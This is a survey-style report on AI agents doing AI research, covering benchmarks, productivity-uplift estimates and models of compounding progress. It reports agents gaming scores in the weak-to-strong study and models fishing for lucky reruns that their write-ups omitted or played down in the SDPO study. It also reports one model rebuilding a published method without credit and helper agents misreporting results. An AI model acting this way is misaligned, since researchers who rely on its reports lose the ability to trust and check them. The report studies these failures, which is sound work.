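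In 2025, Zhao and colleagues built the Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark around a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. They gave agents the code behind one record and asked them to reproduce the improvement that led to the next record. The agents struggled, even with detailed hints about how the improvement worked.

Models have improved quickly since then. Anthropic has each new Claude model speed up code that trains a small AI model as much as possible, while still passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make the code 4 times faster.

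The 52-times figure is a ratio to the starting code, so it depends on how slow that code was and doesn't mean that Anthropic can train its models 52 times faster. The test also runs on ordinary processors instead of GPUs, according to Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, while a frontier model trains on a huge number of GPUs with code that engineers have already spent years speeding up. Karpathy's nanochat is a better guide to the gains on well-tuned code. His agent cut its training time by 11%, a speed-up of about 1.12 times. A human researcher would presumably also get past a 4-times speed-up if given a month instead of a day.

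Prime Intellect, a company that builds tools for training AI, ran a larger public test in August 2026. It gave 18 models the optimiser version of the speedrunning contest, in 153 runs. The optimiser is the part of a training program that uses the slope of the loss to change the parameters. The task is to train a model with 124 million parameters to a fixed loss in as few steps as possible. The agents had no internet access and started from a version that took 3,290 steps. The best human version took 2,600.

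| Model | Fewest steps | Share of the gap to the human record |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 2,726 | 82% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2,920 | 54% |
| Kimi K3 | 2,930 | 52% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,018 | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,042 | 36% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 8% |

Luck explains little of the improvement over the starting version, because an agent had to train each winning recipe eight times with seeds it couldn't change. The ranking of the models is less certain. Two runs of the same model were typically about 54 steps apart after a day, so the 10-step gap between Opus 5 and Kimi K3 is too small to rank them. Prime Intellect also continued only the most promising run of each model, and Fable 5's lasted almost nine days while Opus 5's lasted three. But Fable 5 and Opus 5 also led when Prime Intellect compared the models' best runs after equal time or an equal number of experiments.

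Fable 5 made about half of its gain on the first day and the rest over the following week. The agents that METR tested in 2024, by contrast, improved little when given extra time.

GPT-5.5 scored 41.7% on OpenAI's own index of self-improvement skills, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57.9%. These scores can't be compared with Prime Intellect's, but both tests show a large improvement from one model to the next.

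### What the better agents did differently

Almost all the models in Prime Intellect's test thought of the same good ideas, but they tested those ideas differently. A weaker model would try an idea once and drop the whole approach after a bad score, even when its own bug had caused the score. Grok 4.5 twice dropped a useful technique this way.

The stronger models treated a bad score as evidence against one version of an idea rather than the whole idea. They repeated borderline experiments with three seeds and used eight only when the result looked promising. They also retested ideas that had failed before the training recipe changed, and one late retest saved 31 steps. When Fable 5 ran out of single changes that helped, it began testing pairs of changes that each made the model worse alone but helped together. A simple loop that tries one change at a time and undoes it if the score drops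 would never find these pairs.

Prime Intellect gave the agents an estimate of how noisy the scores were, which was slightly too high. In 62 of about 100 runs, the agent measured the noise itself rather than relying on that estimate, and these runs mostly ranked near the top of the table. In 42, the agent also found that running the same code with the same seed gives slightly different results each time, because GPU computations aren't perfectly repeatable. This variation is much smaller than the variation between seeds, so an agent that knows about it can compare two recipes on one seed and detect smaller differences with the same amount of compute.

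None of the 153 runs produced a fundamentally new method. All the winning changes resembled published methods. Prime Intellect couldn't tell whether the models are incapable of new ideas or this contest just rewards careful combination of old ones.

### An open problem with a score

The weak-to-strong project that Anthropic's agents worked on was more open-ended. People may one day have to check the work of AI systems that are better at it than they are. To study this now, researchers use a weak model in place of the human supervisors. The weak model labels a set of examples, getting some wrong, and the researchers train a stronger model on those labels. If the strong model just imitates the weak model, it learns the weak model's mistakes. A good training method would get the strong model to use what it has already learned and do better than the weak one.

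In the main experiment by Wen and colleagues, each example was a pair of chatbot replies, and the models had to predict which one people preferred. The weak model had half a billion parameters and the strong one 4 billion. The score was the share of the performance gap that a method recovered:

$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{A - A_{\text{weak}}}{A_{\text{strong}} - A_{\text{weak}}}$$

Here $A$ is the strong model's accuracy after training on the weak model's labels, $A_{\text{weak}}$ is the weak model's accuracy, and $A_{\text{strong}}$ is the strong model's accuracy after training on correct labels. If the weak model is right 60% of the time and the strong one could reach 80%, recovering 23% of the gap would mean an accuracy of 64.6%, and recovering 97% would mean 79.4%.

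Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 23%. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 recovered 97% in five days. The agents worked a combined 800 hours and cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour.

Some of the agents' methods were simple. One method, which recovered 75% of the gap, kept only the half of the training examples whose labels seemed most reliable. It rated a label as more reliable if the strong model's internal representation placed the example close to others with the same label. Wen and colleagues say the agents succeeded in many directions that the researchers had expected to fail.

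The comparison with the two researchers is uneven. The agents worked far more hours and were free to invent methods, while the researchers tuned existing ones. The agents could also submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so part of the 97% may come from fitting the test data. People also helped the agents by choosing the problem and how to score it, and by giving each agent a different broad direction to explore. Without assigned directions, the agents converged on a few approaches and did worse.

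The agents also cheated in ways the researchers had not predicted. One trick was to change a single prediction, resubmit and see whether the score rose. In the maths version of the task, agents noticed that the most common answer to a problem was often correct, so they could ignore the weak model. In the programming version, they ran the programs to see which worked. Wen and colleagues therefore used these two versions only to check whether methods from the chat version also worked there. The best method worked on both, while another worked on maths but failed on programming.

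The researchers then tried one of the better methods, which had recovered 78% of the gap, on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It improved the result by half a percentage point, which could easily be chance. They suspect they set it up badly, because they had tried only one way of asking Sonnet 4 which reply it preferred. They also say the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the models and data the agents started with. A method that took five days to find can therefore need much more work before it helps a real product, and some of that work may fall to people.

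### When the agent needs a new method

ResearchGym, from February 2026, was a harder test of whether agents can invent new methods. It took five well-regarded papers, kept their data, scoring programs and baselines, and removed the new method each had proposed. An agent running GPT-5 beat the baselines in only one of 15 attempts. It rushed, managed its time badly and relied too much on weak ideas. But in one run it also beat a published method, so it could do good research, but not reliably.

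METR gave Claude Mythos Preview an unpublished machine learning problem whose solution depended on five main insights. The model found four of them, compared with two for Opus 4.6, according to *METR*, an online profile of the organisation. An experienced engineer would have needed several days to a week to come up with, implement and test these ideas. But Mythos Preview was poor at telling good ideas from bad ones, tested its hypotheses too little and drew overconfident conclusions.

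*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) tested whether newer models could match the human discovery of SDPO, a method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol hadn't seen the recent paper on SDPO. Each got 3,000 GPU-hours and a strong baseline, and had to invent a training method that would beat it.

Fable 5's method didn't help. Sol's seemed to achieve 35% of SDPO's improvement, but it made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared the methods after equal training time and left out gains from breaking the task's rules, the figure fell to 15%. Even that 15% seemed to come from copying methods Sol already had access to.

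Both models also made their results look better than they were. After failing to make progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored well by chance. Both wrote in their reasoning that this would falsely inflate the score, and Fable 5 called its reruns "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of the model). Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both write-ups described the new mechanisms at length, although these had very little effect. A researcher who delegates a project like this has to check everything that comes back, which takes away much of the benefit.

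By the time Owen and Bye finished, newer models had come out that had probably been trained on the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, without mentioning it. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several bad experiments. Neither model matched the paper's results. So these models had trouble carrying out the idea even when they didn't have to invent it, which is harder to explain by a lack of creativity.

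### Questions without a score

All these tests gave the agent a number to improve. Researchers often have no such number, and peer review is a poor substitute for one. When the AI conference NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of them. A company can also submit many AI-written papers and publicise only the ones that are accepted.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, 2026) used a different method, which they call a shadow evaluation. They took the main research question from each of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS but were not yet public. An agent worked on each question without seeing the paper, and one of the paper's authors graded the result as if reviewing it for the conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other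 was how to detect when the data given to TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables, has changed enough to make its predictions unreliable.

The agents ran Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, extra money for GPUs and full web access. The reviewers rejected both papers, giving the personas paper a 2 and the TabPFN paper a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6.

The engineering went well. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired broken GPU machines and ran hundreds of experiments. The researchers had to fix only one software fault. This surprised people: before the test, nine of eleven collaborators had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve. Both reviewers also found the agents' first hypotheses sensible and similar to their own early ideas. The failures came later, and Kirgis and colleagues sort them into five kinds:

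1. The agents had poor judgment about what makes a result publishable. They tested their ideas on small, artificial or hand-picked data, then presented the failures as findings. After a few signals inside TabPFN didn't work, one agent concluded that no such signal could.
2. They responded to criticism without creativity. AI reviewers raised many of the objections that the human reviewers made later, and the agents answered by adding caveats and narrowing their claims.
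3. They didn't go back and start again. The TabPFN agent had rejected six approaches within 14 hours. It had more than 100 hours left, but it never tried a fundamentally different one.
4. They used their time and money badly. The personas agent planned 42 hours of exploration and stopped after five. Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent.
5. They gradually stopped following instructions. Both papers exceeded the nine-page limit, which would have been enough for NeurIPS to reject them without review.

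A second test on the TabPFN question used GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex to check whether Opus 4.8 or the software around it had caused the problems. Sol found better data but otherwise made most of the same mistakes. It also managed its budget badly, but in the opposite way from Opus, spending all $3,000 in just over two days, mostly trying out hypotheses, which left little to test the best one properly.

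Unlike Owen and Bye, Kirgis and colleagues found no serious attempts to game the result. The agents dropped attractive claims when the evidence contradicted them. Helper agents misreported results five times, but the main agent caught every case. The findings may differ because the agents in the Kirgis study had no single number they could raise by luck.

Two papers is a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The reviewers may also have preferred their own approach to the question. Several of the researchers acknowledge that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. The agents also had to submit a paper whatever happened, which may have pushed them towards writing up a failure. Still, neither rejection was close, and the agents' own AI reviewer never accepted a draft in about fifteen rounds of revision.

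If that AI reviewer can recognise good research, a company could use its verdicts to train better research agents. But both papers deserved rejection, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well.

### Choosing the next step

Research judgment also involves many small decisions, such as whether to rerun an experiment or look for a bug. Anthropic tested Claude models on these decisions using real Claude Code sessions from early 2026, in which its researchers were investigating problems such as a training run that kept crashing. It picked 129 moments when the researcher chose a direction that turned out to be a detour. The models were given only the work up to that point and suggested a next step. Another copy of Claude, which was shown how the session ended, judged whether the model's suggestion or the researcher's choice was better.

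Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51% of the time. Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. With only 129 cases, each figure could be off by about 8 points either way. The improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

Mythos Preview could score 64% on this test and still have worse judgment than the researchers overall. Suppose a model and a researcher are equally good and their mistakes are unrelated. On the worst tenth of the researcher's choices, the model would do better about 95% of the time, because its average choice is being compared with a bad one. Real mistakes are related, since a confusing situation can mislead both, so an equally good model would score below 95%, but still well above half. Anthropic agrees that the comparison isn't like-for-like and uses the test to track progress between models.

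The judge had the results of the researcher's choice, but it had to guess how the model's suggestion would have turned out because nobody tried it.

### Why the same model succeeds and fails

Opus 4.8 closed 39% of the gap to the human record in Prime Intellect's contest, but its papers in the shadow evaluations fell far short of acceptance. Differences in the quality of feedback probably explain much of this. In the contest, an agent that drops an idea too early can easily try it again, and the loss shows whether dropping it was a mistake. In the TabPFN project, the agent first had to judge whether its experiment was a fair test of the idea, which no program could check.

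Agents also get much further with known ideas on some problems than on others. In the training contest, they came close to the human record by carefully combining published techniques. But the models had to discover SDPO themselves, and a reliable score and 3,000 GPU-hours weren't enough for them to do it.

More persistence doesn't seem to fix this. Prime Intellect reminded its agents of the goal whenever they got stuck. GPT-5.6 Sol got a similar push in the shadow evaluations, where the software around it restarted it with a new review of its draft whenever it stopped early, but its paper still made no original contribution.

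People disagree about how much this weakness matters. Anthropic argues that ideas as important as the transformer come years apart, and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude already does well. Wen and colleagues question whether agents need good taste if they can try a wide enough variety of ideas. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay by two of the researchers behind the shadow evaluations, disagrees. It predicts fast progress on things that are easy to measure, such as efficiency, but doubts that this will lead to broad self-improvement.

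Trying many different ideas is a good substitute for judgment about which ones are worth testing when experiments are quick, as they were in the weak-to-strong project, where each training run took less than two hours. It works much less well when a single test uses thousands of GPUs for weeks, because somebody then has to choose which ideas to test.

### Have newer models closed the gap?

The newest models are better at tasks that can be scored. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and called it "a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks", mainly because it did so well on a low-budget version of the speedrunning contest. METR thought the model probably couldn't fully automate AI research, but was uncertain.

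Judgment seems to have improved less. Anthropic found "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment" in biology trials of Mythos 5.2, according to passages quoted in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026). For example, the model overestimated the novelty of a small variation on existing work. Biology isn't AI research, but Owen and Bye saw the same fault in Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

For *FrontierPhysics* (2026), 42 physicists turned their own research into 56 projects, each of which an agent had to take from reading the literature to writing a paper. The best of 22 models passed 46 of 168 attempts (27%). Frontier agents failed mainly because their reasoning wasn't rigorous enough or because they lacked an expert's intuition. Gaps in physics knowledge and mistakes in carrying out the work mattered less.

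Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026) describes a comparable new test for machine learning, in which agents have 12 hours to design their own experiments and measures of success. All five models in the first round fell short of the target on the test's 25 problems.

*A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a twelve-week experiment in which 936 agents from 35 laboratories wrote studies and reviewed one another's work. The agents reliably found mistakes when they ran the code, but they had few new ideas. Almost a third of the agents in the first laboratory openly corrected a claim of their own before publishing it, which Maier says human scientists struggle to do.

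Newer models can also repeat old mistakes when they try to correct them. After their pilot runs, Kirgis and colleagues asked Fable 5 to improve the software that guided their agents. The model made sweeping changes based on a single example and missed the main problems.

Some tests may understate the abilities of the models that companies use internally. Kirgis and colleagues say that Anthropic deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research, so the public version may do worse at this work than the model Anthropic's own staff use. They planned to repeat their test on more papers with GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 5 and Fable 5, but OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models than these.

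## How much faster research goes

If AI speeds up some of a researcher's tasks, the whole job speeds up by less, because the other tasks take as long as before. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives the size of the effect. If a share $f$ of the work becomes $k$ times faster, the whole becomes

$$\frac{1}{(1-f) + f/k}$$

times faster. Suppose an agent makes 60% of the work ten times faster. With $f = 0.6$ and $k = 10$, the whole job goes 2.2 times faster. Ten hours of work now take 4.6 hours, and four of those hours are work that the agent doesn't help with. Even an agent that did its 60% instantly would only raise the figure to 2.5.

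By the same law, AI has to help with at least 75% of a researcher's work to make them four times as fast, even if it does that work instantly, and with 83% if it makes that work ten times faster. If Claude had instantly done the 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development that it led in August 2026, and helped with nothing else, all of that research and development together would have gone only 1.35 times as fast. Any larger speedup depends on how much AI helps with the tasks that people still lead.

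### What eight times as much code is worth

Anthropic calls the eightfold rise in the code its engineers merge each day "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". In July 2026 Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to work out how much extra research that rise represents. He was estimating uplift in the strict sense of how many times faster researchers without AI would have to do everything to get the same benefit.

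Amdahl's law can't account for the eightfold rise in code, because it applies only if every piece of research needs a fixed amount of code and a fixed amount of everything else. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time, making it instant could at most double the research, which would need only twice as much code. Anthropic's staff produced eight times as much code, so they must be using more of it for each piece of research, perhaps by testing more versions of an idea.

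Kwa therefore assumes that extra code can partly make up for a lack of other work. In the simplest version, research output is

$$Y = q_{\text{code}}^{\,\beta} \times q_{\text{other}}^{\,1-\beta}$$

where $q_{\text{code}}$ and $q_{\text{other}}$ are the amounts of code and other work, and $\beta$ is the share of time that researchers spent on code before AI. If the amount of code rises by a factor $M$ and other work stays the same, output rises by $M^\beta$. With $M = 8$ and $\beta = 0.5$, the uplift is $\sqrt{8}$, or 2.83.

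The result barely changes if code is a better or worse substitute for other work:

| How well code replaces other work | Coding speed-up per hour | Time now spent coding | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorly | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| Moderately | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| Well | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |

If code is a poor substitute for other research work, researchers would write eight times as much code only if coding had become extremely fast, and that speed would also leave them more time for other work. If code is a good substitute, they would spend most of the day coding, so a smaller speed-up would produce the same amount. Kwa points out that the two effects cancel so neatly only because 8 happens to be close to $e^2$, about 7.4.

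The assumption about time matters much more. Kwa chose 50% because it was roughly the median of what people considered reasonable when asked. At 30% the same formula gives an uplift of 1.9, and at 70% it gives 4.3.

Kwa's estimate falls to between 2.3 and 2.7 if AI speeds up high-stakes code much less than routine code. AI may also use more lines to do the same thing. In a METR trial from early 2025, ten developers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. Taking the middle of that range cuts the eightfold rise to 4.4-fold and the uplift to about 2. Some of the code is also barely useful. Kwa's colleagues have had AI build things they wouldn't have coded by hand, such as a diagram of how a project's tasks depend on each other.

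On the other hand, Kwa assumed that AI helps only with code. If it also made other work 1.3 times as fast, the 2.83 would rise to 3.22. Kwa concludes that the uplift from coding agents is probably above 2, with a central estimate of about 2.5.

Others at METR disagree. Nate Rush, who commented on a draft, considers a twofold uplift plausible but thinks Kwa relies too heavily on one number. Rush argues that if AI's code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, Anthropic's staff are writing closer to 2.5 times as much useful code. Kwa's formula would then give an uplift of about 1.6.

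### What researchers report

In March 2026 Anthropic also polled 130 people from its research teams. The median answer was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. The question covered only projects they would have worked on anyway, which should have excluded most extra work of little value. Anthropic still expects the true figure to be somewhat lower, partly because METR has found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

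METR's early-2025 trial is the clearest evidence that people overestimate how much AI speeds them up. METR randomly decided which tasks experienced open-source developers could do with AI. The developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's researchers overestimated by the same factor, their true uplift would be about 2.7 instead of 4. This correction is only a rough guide, because the developers in the trial had less experience with AI than Anthropic's researchers, which was part of the reason it slowed them down.

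According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), newer models speed developers up, but METR no longer trusts this kind of trial to show by how much. Some developers refused to take part because they might have had to work without AI, and others held back the tasks they expected AI to speed up most. Many also run several agents at once, so the time spent on a single task is a less useful measure than it used to be. METR (2026) therefore thinks its later estimate is probably a lower bound. METR also paid developers less the second time, $50 an hour instead of $150.

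The more useful AI becomes, the harder it is to find a fair comparison group, so METR has turned to surveys. Its survey of technical workers asked about value as well as speed. If AI lets someone write ten reports in the time one used to take, but only the first was needed, speed has risen tenfold with no gain in value. METR (2026) thinks speed measures probably overstate the gain in value for this reason. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) puts the survey's estimates at 1.4 to 2 times. The workers came from many organisations, so Anthropic's researchers could well gain more than the workers surveyed.

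### When the processors are already busy

A researcher who designs experiments twice as fast still has to wait for a machine to run them. If a laboratory's processors are already busy, faster researchers may only make the queue longer. The agents also need processors, which leaves fewer for experiments. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used by internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

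How serious this is depends on how well thinking can replace computing. Kwa uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, in which the speed of research is

$$(\text{labour})^{0.55} \times (\text{computing})^{0.45}$$

If agents double the effective labour but take 20% of the processors away from experiments, research goes $2^{0.55} \times 0.8^{0.45} = 1.32$ times as fast. The laboratory would be worse off only if the agents took more than 57% of the processors. But if labour can't replace computing at all, and the laboratory is short of processors, losing 20% of them makes research 20% slower however good the agents are.

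*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tried to measure how well labour can substitute for computing, and got opposite results from two economic models. In the first, labour was a good substitute. In the second, which accounted for experiments having to grow as frontier models grow, it was hardly a substitute. Data on computing and wages were scarce, so neither result is secure. The important question is whether a laboratory can learn what it needs from small experiments. Karpathy's nanochat results show only that findings from one small model can carry over to another small model.

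An agent can get more from the same processors by choosing experiments better. The preference model that Foster and colleagues tested took about 15 hours to reach a score that had previously taken 24, which is like having 1.6 times as many processors. An agent can also catch a bug before an experiment starts, which avoids wasting the whole run.

Faster work between experiments helps even when no processor is idle. Suppose an experiment takes two days, and the analysis and coding before the next one take three. If AI cuts those three days to half a day, the project can run twice as many experiments in a month. The laboratory runs no more experiments in total, because other projects were already using the processors during the gaps. But it can work on fewer projects at once and have each experiment build on more earlier results. Autoresearch needed about twice as much GPU time when it ran its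 experiments in parallel, so learning from each experiment before starting the next can save a lot of GPU time.

In August 2026, OpenAI ran more experiments per active experimenter than at any time since tracking began in January 2025. But it also had far more computing power by then, so agents may account for only part of the increase.

Estimates vary widely of how much faster researchers would have to work to double the overall pace of progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses about five times faster, and interprets the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, as implying about eight. Anthropic said the uplift would have to be roughly ten times what it had observed, or about 40 times, which Redwood Research finds very hard to believe. The last column applies each estimate to the fourfold uplift that Anthropic's staff reported,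 assuming a formula of the same type as Greenblatt's.

| Estimate | Labour speed-up that doubles progress | Progress with a fourfold uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt | 3.5 | 2.1 times |
| Redwood Research | 5 | 1.8 times |
| AI Futures Project | 8 | 1.6 times |
| Anthropic | 40 | 1.3 times |

A laboratory could therefore have researchers who are four times as productive and still progress only 30% faster. The estimates also assume that computing stays constant, but laboratories are increasing it. Kwa says it is tripling every year, and by Greenblatt's formula that alone adds about 60% a year to research effort.

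### Time spent checking

People also have to check what agents produce. Suppose a task would take a researcher one hour, an agent succeeds with probability $p$, and checking its work takes a fraction $c$ of an hour. If the agent fails, the researcher does the task by hand. Delegating then makes the researcher

$$\frac{1}{c + (1-p)}$$

times as fast on average. Take the success rates that OpenAI estimated for its agents, 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing inference and serving code. If checking takes 10% as long as doing the task, delegating makes the researcher 3.2 times as fast at the monitoring and 1.2 times as fast at the coding. If it takes 30% as long, the figures are 2.0 and 0.95, so the researcher would be better off writing the serving code alone.

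This understates how much agents help, because a failed attempt often contains something useful, but it also overstates it, because the researcher may not notice every failure. A researcher can quickly tell whether a crashed job now runs, but the misleading write-ups that Owen and Bye got from their agents needed checking from beginning to end.

If someone checks everything, even a perfect agent can't make the researcher more than $1/c$ times as fast, so a company that wants larger gains has to check faster or check less. Code review is no longer the only bottleneck at Anthropic, since employees working with AI now produce far more ideas, tools and simulations than the company can pursue.

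As agents improve, the tasks they can't do take up more of the working day. In the first example, work the agent didn't help with grew from 40% of the researcher's time to 87%. Making the agent ten times faster again would raise the overall speedup only from 2.2 times to 2.5. If it instead kept its original speed but helped with 80% of the work rather than 60%, the speedup would be 3.6 times. A model with better research judgment, or one that could reliably check other models' work, would therefore speed up research more than a model that wrote the same code faster.

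### METR's estimate for Anthropic

One can measure how fast a company's models are improving instead of adding up the effects on separate tasks. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data on test results, computing and staff numbers. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

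The main evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into a single scale. Since October 2025 the scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other companies' models, the figure fell to 1.4. One possible reason is that the index understated how capable Anthropic's earlier models were, which would make the later improvement look too large.

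METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If the rate of progress rose from 1 to 1.9, AI would account for 0.72 of the extra 0.9, so AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Applying Greenblatt's formula to Kwa's 2.83 gives 1.77. The two estimates use different data, so their agreement is mildly reassuring, but both are uncertain enough that it could be a coincidence.

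METR thinks other causes of the acceleration were also important in late 2025. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR is confident faster growth in training computing wasn't one of them. Reasoning models are a possible cause. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to these models. But OpenAI had released o1 by the end of 2024, well before October 2025. The arrival of reasoning models therefore can't explain METR's result by itself, though later improvements to them could explain part of it.

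METR's finding also counts against the strictest version of the computing objection. If progress depended entirely on computing, its pace couldn't have doubled while computing for training grew no faster than before. But computing for experiments might have grown faster, and outsiders can't check because Anthropic redacted the evidence. METR says that researchers at both organisations, who could see the redacted evidence, were still very unsure how to interpret it.

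The improvement comes mainly from AI helping researchers. Globaia reports METR's view that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although Anthropic's researchers see "signs of life". The estimate also covers only well-specified tasks, which agents do best, so messier work may have sped up less.

In April 2026, Anthropic said AI was "well short of" doubling the company's overall pace of progress. By early November it was telling investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. To meet that threshold, progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI must plausibly be the cause. Ajeya Cotra reads METR's report as showing that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). Cotra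 works at METR but had no part in the assessment and didn't see the redacted evidence.

### Whether the gains compound

A company whose research goes twice as fast may stay at that speed, or its better models may speed up research further and lead to still better models. This cycle continues only if AI's contribution to research grows faster than new ideas become harder to find.

Let $S$ be the level of a company's AI software, meaning how much useful work its AI gets from a given amount of computing. A simple model is

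$$\text{growth rate of } S \;\propto\; S^{\,a-b}$$

Here $a$, the return to research effort, measures how strongly better software speeds up the search for further improvements, and $b$ measures how much harder those improvements become to find. For example, researchers can remove duplicate text from a dataset only once, and then they have to look for something less obvious.

Each doubling of $S$ takes $2^{b-a}$ times as long as the one before. The table gives examples for when $b = 1$ and the first doubling takes a year.

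| Return to research ($a$) | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 13% less time | 5.8 years |
| 1.0 | The same time | 10 years |
| 0.7 | 23% more time | 30 years |

With $a = 1.2$, the formula predicts infinitely many doublings in less than eight years. That can't happen, because no program can get unlimited work from a limited machine, but progress could become very fast before reaching that limit. The threshold for this acceleration is $a/b = 1$.

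Economists estimate $a/b$ by counting how many times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, estimates that the efficiency of running AI models has risen about 2.5-fold a year while research staff at frontier laboratories grew about 2.4-fold, which gives a ratio of 1.07. Tadepalli compares this with earlier estimates by Eth and Davidson, Davidson and Houlden, Erdil and colleagues, and Ho and Whitfill:

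| Estimate | Area | $a/b$ | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli | Running AI models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several areas | None given | 1–4 |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but most of the ranges also include values below it.

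These figures are probably too high for a company with a fixed number of processors. They come from years when laboratories were adding processors as well as people, and some of the progress came from the extra processors. If both grew at about the same rate and Greenblatt's formula is right, the effective return with computing fixed is 0.55 times $a$, because better software adds only labour. Progress then accelerates only if $a/b$ exceeds 1.8. With $a = 1.2$ and $b = 1$, each doubling would take 27% more time than the last instead of 13% less. Only Ho and Whitfill's figure for language models is above 1.8, and only slightly. If labour can't replace computing at all, the gains don't compound.

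Tadepalli's own model considers only the processors that run AI researchers, not computing for experiments. In it, AI must become efficient enough that the same processors can do more and more research, and it must be able to do a growing share of the tasks. With efficiency gains alone, the tasks that still need people limit the overall speed, as in Amdahl's law. If only the share of tasks grows, the company has to spread the same processors over more work.

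Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations, drawing each uncertain number from a range that covers the published evidence. Progress accelerated by itself in 49% of them, and efficiency was the weaker of the two conditions in 80%. Tadepalli warns against treating the 49% as the probability of runaway progress, because the data are poor and come from the past. The model leaves out experiments, which makes the result too optimistic, but it also doesn't allow for AI with better research judgment than any person, which makes the result too pessimistic.

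Cunningham and colleagues estimate that doubling the efficiency of a company's training methods raises its model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index by about 4.5 points. For progress to sustain itself, that gain has to make the company's research about twice as productive, which is roughly 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching from Opus 4.7 to 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

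They estimate that the actual gain has been about 9% per point. This assumes a fourfold uplift over the 16 points separating Opus 4.8 from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out when the uplift from AI was close to nothing. They consider the fourfold figure too high, and Kwa's figure of 2.5 would give only about 6% per point. Both results are averages over more than a year, however, and Cunningham and colleagues think each point is now worth more than it used to be, so the gain from the latest points may be closer to 15% than the averages suggest.

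Even if the gains start to compound, they may soon stop. Suppose training a model involves two processes that cost the same, and AI can improve only one of them. Progress will look rapid at first, but even when the improved process costs almost nothing, the total cost will still be about half of what it was. Some improvements also have a limit. If code already uses half of a processor's capacity, no agent can make it more than twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues call such periods of rapid progress "growth spurts", and they expect AI to help most with parts of training where it can check its results with few resources.

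AI companies can also speed up progress by buying more processors. Better models bring in more revenue and investment, which pay for more computing, which leads to better models. This feedback loop is slower than software improvement because chips and power stations take time to build, but it could keep progress accelerating when software alone would not. If spending on computing slowed, software progress might slow too, since researchers have made many of their past discoveries while scaling up.

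### Are improved systems better at improving?

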